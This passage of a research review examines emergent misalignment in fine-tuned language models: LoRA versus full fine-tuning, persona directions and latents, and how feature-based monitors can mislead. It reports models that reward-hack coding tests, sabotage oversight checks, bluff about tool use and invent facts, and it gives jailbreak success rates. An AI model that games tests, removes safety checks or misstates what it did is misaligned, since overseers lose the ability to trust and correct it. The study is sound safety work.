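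Resistance to dark traits did not always go with resistance to harmful requests. Averaged over all training lengths on the maths data, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time against the Llama trained with the penalty, the highest rate for any objective, compared with 8.5 per cent for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting had the opposite result after long training, with few successful jailbreaks but clear persona drift. The refusal-only view implies that the two can change separately. However, the averages may hide a benefit of the penalty, which Vennemeyer and colleagues say limited the rise in successful jailbreaks late in training.

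None of these models learned to answer harmful requests. The study shows that a questionnaire can detect drift after long training on almost anything, so a model trained to comply with harmful requests needs to be compared with a copy trained for just as long on harmless answers. Kabir and Tiganj compared their trained models only with the originals.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Many people who fine-tune open models cannot afford to adjust every weight. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

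*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The matrix *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, where *r*, called the rank, limits how many independent changes the correction can make. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 26 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts about 328,000, or 1.25 per cent as many.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that LoRA produced more misalignment than full fine-tuning on one kind of data, even though LoRA makes a smaller change to the model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure code examples from the original study of emergent misalignment. With LoRA at rank 32, 3.4 per cent of the model's answers to eight general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. Both results held across four pairs of training runs.

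They also measured movement along a misaligned-persona direction, which they extracted by contrasting misaligned answers with aligned ones. Their measure is the fine-tuning shift divided by the total distance the average activation moved:

cosine = (movement along the persona direction) / (total movement)

With LoRA at rank 1, the model moved 88 units in total and 15.1 units towards the persona, giving 15.1 / 88 = 0.17. With full fine-tuning it moved 154 units in total and 16.1 units away from the persona, giving −16.1 / 154 = −0.10. Higher ranks fell in between:

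| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The LoRA rows come from a single run at each rank, which is why the figure for rank 32 differs from the 3.4 per cent above. In Drake and Eberstadt's explanation, a model with few trainable parameters cannot easily learn a separate skill for writing insecure code, so training strengthens an existing persona that is somewhat likely to write it. With more parameters, the model can learn the narrow skill directly. Consistent with this, steering the original model towards the persona reduced its loss on insecure code, but after full fine-tuning the same steering made almost no difference.

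Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona by nearly the same amount whether the training code was secure or insecure. The negative cosine is therefore probably a by-product of the method rather than a sign that the model had become more benign.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested Giordani's claim that misalignment is a return to the base model, by measuring movement along the direction from the base model to the instruct model. All the fine-tuned instruct models moved strongly back towards the base, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80, regardless of the training method or whether the code was secure. But only LoRA on insecure code produced much misalignment, so moving back towards the base was not enough to make these models malicious. Part of the movement may have come from training the models on plain text without the usual chat format.

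The advantage of full fine-tuning may be limited. LoRA at low ranks caused little misalignment in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, so comparing the two methods in models the size of Kabir and Tiganj's might have shown no difference. Wang and colleagues produced misalignment in GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code. In Qwen2.5-32B, the whole effect involves a few per cent of answers.

### What is taught and how hard training pushes

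When Drake and Eberstadt replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, full fine-tuning no longer prevented misalignment. About 22 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with 1 per cent after good medical advice. The method and the model were the same, so the difference must come from the training data. LoRA and reinforcement learning did not prevent misalignment either. The 14B version became misaligned when Nadaf used LoRA to train it on bad advice, and o3-mini became misaligned when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers.

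The important feature of the data was not how harmful it looked. Drake and Eberstadt had each dataset rated for explicit harm, then used full fine-tuning on all four:

| Training data | Explicit harm (rating) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% |

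They suggest that a dataset's effect depends on how close it lies to the misaligned persona in the model's representations, but their direct measure of this distance was weak. Answers to harmful requests would probably rate high for explicit harm, but on this evidence, that rating alone does little to predict how far training on them would misalign a model.

The apparent purpose of the request also affected the outcome. In another experiment on the larger model, Drake and Eberstadt kept LoRA and the insecure code but presented each task as a legitimate security exercise for which the user wanted flawed code. Misalignment fell from 4.75 per cent to zero. Nadaf found no such benefit from an educational framing in the 14B version, but insecure code causes little misalignment in that version to begin with.

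To test the strength of training separately, Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning on insecure code with a penalty for moving the weights:

penalty = λ × (distance from the original weights)²

As the penalty on weight changes increased, the share of coherent answers rose from 59 to 99 per cent and the model stopped writing insecure code, but misalignment stayed at about 1 per cent or less. Smaller weight changes therefore did not make the model adopt the misaligned persona, so the contrast with LoRA depends on which changes the method allows and not on their total size.

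Steering a model away from the persona during training can increase misalignment if the training data encourages that persona. Drake and Eberstadt did this to Qwen2.5-7B while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24 to 50 per cent, averaged over three runs, while steering in random directions resulted in 15.5 to 19.4 per cent. They think training compensated by strengthening the persona further. Nadaf points out that this differs from removing the persona from the activations altogether, which reduced misalignment in both studies.

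Applied to Kabir and Tiganj's models, this evidence suggests that the intensity of the imitation training caused most of the lost ability and probably much of the lost recognition of harm. The high learning rate is the most likely cause, but a run with matched settings is needed to confirm this. Reinforcement learning, however, seems to have taught the models to claim they had carried out actions that were impossible for them and to make up facts about things that do not exist. In a test about such things, the share of questions that Llama answered as if the things were real rose from 16 to 97 per cent, and Qwen's from 61 to 99 per cent.

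These models had lost little general ability, so damage is a poor explanation. A model rewarded for never declining could easily learn to answer even when it has no true answer to give. Weight editing, which uses no reward, left Llama's rate at 12.5 per cent, slightly below the original's, but raised Qwen's to 75.5 per cent. Imitation raised the rates about as much as reinforcement learning did, to 98 per cent in Llama and 97 per cent in Qwen, but the imitation-trained models' answers were often confused.

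Brief further training that rewarded the models for admitting what they could not do cut the rate of false claims to 2 per cent in Llama and 79 per cent in Qwen. Both models remained almost as willing as before to answer harmful requests. The false claims had therefore accompanied compliance but were not necessary for it.

This is a change in how a compliance-trained model treats ordinary users, and the refusal-only view does not predict it unless admitting ignorance counts as refusal. The model becomes less honest in the way an assistant too eager to please would, but shows no sign of malice. Kabir and Tiganj did not test whether any of their models gave malicious advice to people who asked for ordinary help. The models trained by reinforcement learning would be the best to test, because they kept most of their abilities, so malicious advice from them would be hard to dismiss as a result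 of damage.

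## Whether a more active persona feature shows a misaligned model

If the toxic persona latent became more active after reinforcement learning taught a model to answer harmful requests, that alone would not show that the model's character had changed, though supporters of the bad-character view would count it as evidence. Such a feature can become more active in a model that gives no malicious answers and stay inactive in a model that gives them. Its activation may also depend on the text the model is processing, regardless of who is speaking.

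### Rises without misaligned answers

Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Latent #10 became substantially more active when 5 per cent of the examples contained insecure code or wrong health advice, but the copies still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

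Wang and colleagues suggest that the latent could serve as an early warning. Their misalignment score counts only answers that the grader marks 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of evil, so milder changes leave it at zero. The score can also miss rare misaligned answers. If researchers sample 1,000 independent answers and find none misaligned, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, which would matter in a product with millions of users. The latent's average activity can show a small change long before any answer is marked 4 or 5.

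However, this warning is early only in the sense that the latent rises with less bad data than it takes to produce misbehaviour. The copies trained on 5 per cent bad data did not go on to misbehave, and the copies that did were separate ones trained on more bad data. The 5 per cent copies may have correctly learned that this assistant occasionally gives a bad answer, without becoming disposed to harm anyone. If so, a company that rejected every model with a raised latent might reject some harmless ones. Sampling many more answers from the 5 per cent copies would help to show whether they are disposed to harm.

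In another experiment, a more active latent did accompany some remaining bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues took a copy of the model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on good health advice. Misalignment fell to 0.5 per cent, but latent #10 stayed above its original level. This copy was also more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code.

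Reward hacking gives the early-warning reading its best support. The copy of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0 per cent for misalignment. Yet latent #10 was more active in it than in a control copy trained on answers that did not cheat, though less active than in copies trained on bad advice or insecure code. The researchers then looked for subtler faults:

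- In the tool deception test, a question requires a tool the model does not have, and the model may confidently state an answer anyway.
- In the oversight sabotage test, the model has a chance to remove a safety check while making a system more efficient.
- In the impossible facts test, a question concerns events after the model's knowledge ends.

The cheating copy did worse than the control on all three. A version of o3-mini that learned to cheat about 80 per cent of the time during reinforcement learning also did worse on the first two. So the latent was highly active in a model with real faults that the main test did not detect.

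The toxic persona may not have caused all those faults. Steering GPT-4o towards latent #10 increased sabotage and invented facts but did not increase tool deception. The latent that most increased sabotage responds to descriptions of crimes, and a latent for characters who deceive others was among those that most increased tool deception. This matters for compliance training because Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-trained models also claimed to have done things they could not do. If latent #10 were highly active in those models, it might reflect a habit of bluffing to satisfy a grader.

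Other increases look more like false alarms. Vetter and colleagues took 23 latents that could misalign a model through steering, and trained models on the thousand web documents that most activated each one. The latent became more active in 21 cases, and eight of these increases ranked in the top 200. But models trained on these raw documents often produced text that read like a web page instead of answering the user, and they did not become coherently misaligned.

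### Misaligned answers without a rise

Misalignment can also appear while latent #10 is fairly inactive. This happened when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data, which made the model both incoherent and misaligned. On some datasets, this took only 5 to 10 training steps. Among the versions that gave few incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1 per cent for every dataset.

They suspect that the training made the model produce garbled, provocative text, and that some of it happened to be clear and bad enough for the grader to call it misaligned. One such answer was to a user with a pan of burning oil. It correctly warned against water and suggested a damp cloth but, as a careless person might, also recommended flour, which can catch fire.

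A low persona reading therefore does not make a model safe, since the user with the burning pan is in danger whatever produced the advice, but it does help to explain the failure. Kabir and Tiganj's imitation-trained Llama, which could barely do school maths, might well score badly on a misalignment test. If its toxic persona latent also showed little activity, damage to the model would be a better explanation for the score than a misaligned persona.

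This inference is limited because one direction rarely accounts for all of a model's misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the misaligned-persona direction from a Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell only from 21 to 10 per cent. Low activity in latent #10 would therefore be evidence against one particular persona, but the model could still have another.

### Harmful models that describe themselves differently

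A persona is supposed to be a consistent character, so if training gives a model a malicious persona, the malice should show both in how the model describes itself and in how it treats users. Weckauff and colleagues tested this in the six versions of Qwen2.5-32B that they had trained on different kinds of bad data.

They asked each version 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, and a judge model scored the answers for harm. They also showed it 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more. In a third task, the model saw one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and had to say which it was more likely to give. They repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-70B:

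| Training data | Qwen chose the misaligned description | Llama chose the misaligned description | Llama recognised its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Security advice | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 14% | 41% |

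Weckauff and colleagues call the first three kinds of model "coherent-persona" models and the last three "inverted-persona" models. Two of the three inverted Qwen models behaved about as badly as the coherent ones. The researchers generated ten answers to each question and kept the worst. Of these, 97 per cent were harmful for the security model and 92 per cent for the legal model, compared with 87 to 93 per cent for the coherent models and 65 per cent for the insecure-code model.

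Keeping the worst of ten answers inflates all these figures. If a model gave a harmful answer one time in five, ten attempts would include at least one harmful answer 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The two kinds of model can still be compared, because the researchers treated them the same way.

The inverted models also did not fully deny being misaligned. When they rated themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. Training had shifted their self-description, but not enough to change their choice between the two systems. A character that lies about itself could give the same results, but it is unclear why training on legal advice would lead a model to hide its malice when training on medical advice led it to report it openly.

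Measuring harm inside the models would not have distinguished those that called themselves misaligned from those that did not. Weckauff and colleagues computed a harm direction for each model by contrasting its harmful and harmless answers. The direction for the medical model, which called itself misaligned, had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with the directions for the legal and security models, which did not. The directions for the three coherent models had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another, so the ranges overlap.

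Within each model, the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the model describing itself as misaligned. The researchers suggest that models encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment independently, and they treat this analysis as preliminary. The result could also arise because the harm direction came from long answers to social questions and the other from self-rating tasks. The researchers averaged both directions over the words of the answers, so the harm direction might represent harmful text as much as a harmful character.

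### Harmful text and harmful speakers

The main difficulty in applying persona features to compliance fine-tuning is that an answer to a harmful request contains harmful text, which may project onto the "evil" direction no matter what kind of assistant writes it. This objection is an inference from how the measurements work, not a published finding about compliance-trained models.

Some evidence suggests that persona features respond to text as well as character. In real chat logs, latent #10 is highly active on passages that users supplied and themselves flagged as offensive, even though the assistant's character need not have changed. Wang and colleagues also found that the words the latent's direction most resembles inside GPT-4o relate to killing, attacks and executions. But in web documents, the latent is often most active on ordinary words spoken by unpleasant people, which would be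 odd if it detected only violent vocabulary.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two could become confused. Suppose a projection onto "evil" is simply the sum of a contribution from the text and one from the speaker. A phishing email contributes 4 and a refusal contributes −1, because it talks about safety. A malicious speaker adds 3, while a careful or obedient assistant adds nothing. The last column is a reading taken before the model answers a question about baking bread:

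| Model (invented numbers) | Response to a phishing request | Projection over the response | Projection before answering about bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Refuses | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| Obedient | Writes the email | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 |
| Malicious | Writes the email | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 |

On the phishing request, the obedient model has a fine-tuning shift of 4 − (−1) = 5, even though its character has not changed. The malicious model has a shift of 8. A researcher who measured only one of these models, without knowing how much the text contributed, could not tell which one it was. On the bread question, the shifts are 0 and 3, so the models are easy to tell apart. Real activations may not add up this neatly.

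The projection difference has the same weakness to a greater degree. In this example it is 5, the difference between the projections of the phishing email and the original model's refusal. The original model processes both texts, so no change of character can have contributed to the result.

The confound could explain why latent #10 was more active in Wang and colleagues' most misaligned models. Their method allows measurements that include the assistant's answer, so malicious answers could themselves have raised the latent's activity. The rise after training on 5 per cent bad data is much harder to explain this way, because those models gave no answers that counted as misaligned.

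*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that researchers usually compute a steering vector from texts about a state or from responses that show it. The vector's content therefore comes from description. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether the vector also carries a character that the model learned from text.

### Separating the speaker from the text

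The simplest precaution is to ask neutral questions, such as how to bake bread, though this makes the test somewhat less sensitive. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned copies of GPT-4o from aligned ones using the activity of the top latents on a single prompt, but prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour worked better than unrelated everyday instructions. A study of compliance training would probably need many neutral questions to detect a small change.

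Measuring the persona feature before the answer begins excludes the effect of the answer's text, but may not exclude the effect of the model's plan for it. A model about to write a phishing email may already represent that email at the last word of the request. An early measurement is therefore most informative on a neutral question, where there is no harmful answer to plan.

A stricter method also keeps the words of the answer the same, as Nadaf did when comparing descriptions of a reckless and a cautious speaker. About 90 per cent of the resulting persona core lay outside a comparable core for topic, which suggests that Qwen2.5-14B represents who is speaking largely separately from the topic. However, the two descriptions used different words, and traces of those words may remain in the activations.

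The same idea would work for compliance training if researchers gave the original and trained models the same phishing email. The email should contribute about equally to the persona feature's activation in both models, so any remaining difference would have to come from the training. That difference could still reflect greater familiarity with phishing emails, so researchers should repeat the comparison with a harmless text.

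*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) tries to separate persona from content within the activation itself. The method splits the activation into two parts and rescales one of them:

new activation = content part + β × persona part

If the split is right, changing β should change the character of an answer but not its substance. The paper reports that linear classifiers separate the two parts reasonably well, and it treats the effect on the model's answers as the causal check. The split would be hard to learn from compliance data because harmful content and a willing speaker almost always occur together in it. Researchers would do better to learn the split from other data and then apply it to models trained on compliance data.

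Comparing a model with one fine-tuned on benign data helps remove the effects of fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues found that some faults, including hallucination, increased after any fine-tuning, so they subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code. For a model trained to answer harmful requests, the equivalent control would be a copy of the original model trained on harmless requests, with answers of similar length and tone.

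A second control could estimate how much the text itself raises the projection. Researchers could ask the original model to translate a threatening letter, so that it writes menacing words while acting as an ordinary assistant. If the projection rose as much during the translation as it does when a compliance-trained model writes a threat, a change of character would explain little of the rise.

Steering experiments need controls too, because adding any direction to a model may disturb it. Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent when random directions of the same size were added. Only the difference, about 1.7 percentage points, is evidence of an effect specific to the persona direction.

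Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a clearer contrast in OLMo-3. Their persona vectors changed the model's traits 3 to 10 times as much as random directions did. When they recomputed each vector after randomly swapping the labels on the answers used to compute it, the new vectors had almost no effect. The original vectors therefore depend on a real difference between the two sets of answers, but we can't tell from this test whether that difference lies in the speaker or the text, because swapping the labels scrambles both.

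Even a well-controlled steering result shows only that a direction can cause an answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish latents that could cause an answer from those that did, which must also have been active when the model gave it. They recommend testing for the second kind on answers the model itself produced. For a compliance-trained model, this means removing the persona direction while the model writes its own phishing emails.

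If the model refused after researchers removed the persona direction, its compliance would seem to depend on that persona, provided that removing a random direction did not have the same effect. If it kept writing the emails as readily as before, the persona would not be what makes it comply, even if the feature's measured activity had been high. Researchers would still need to ask the model about headaches and debts, since the persona could affect its advice to other users without affecting whether it complies.
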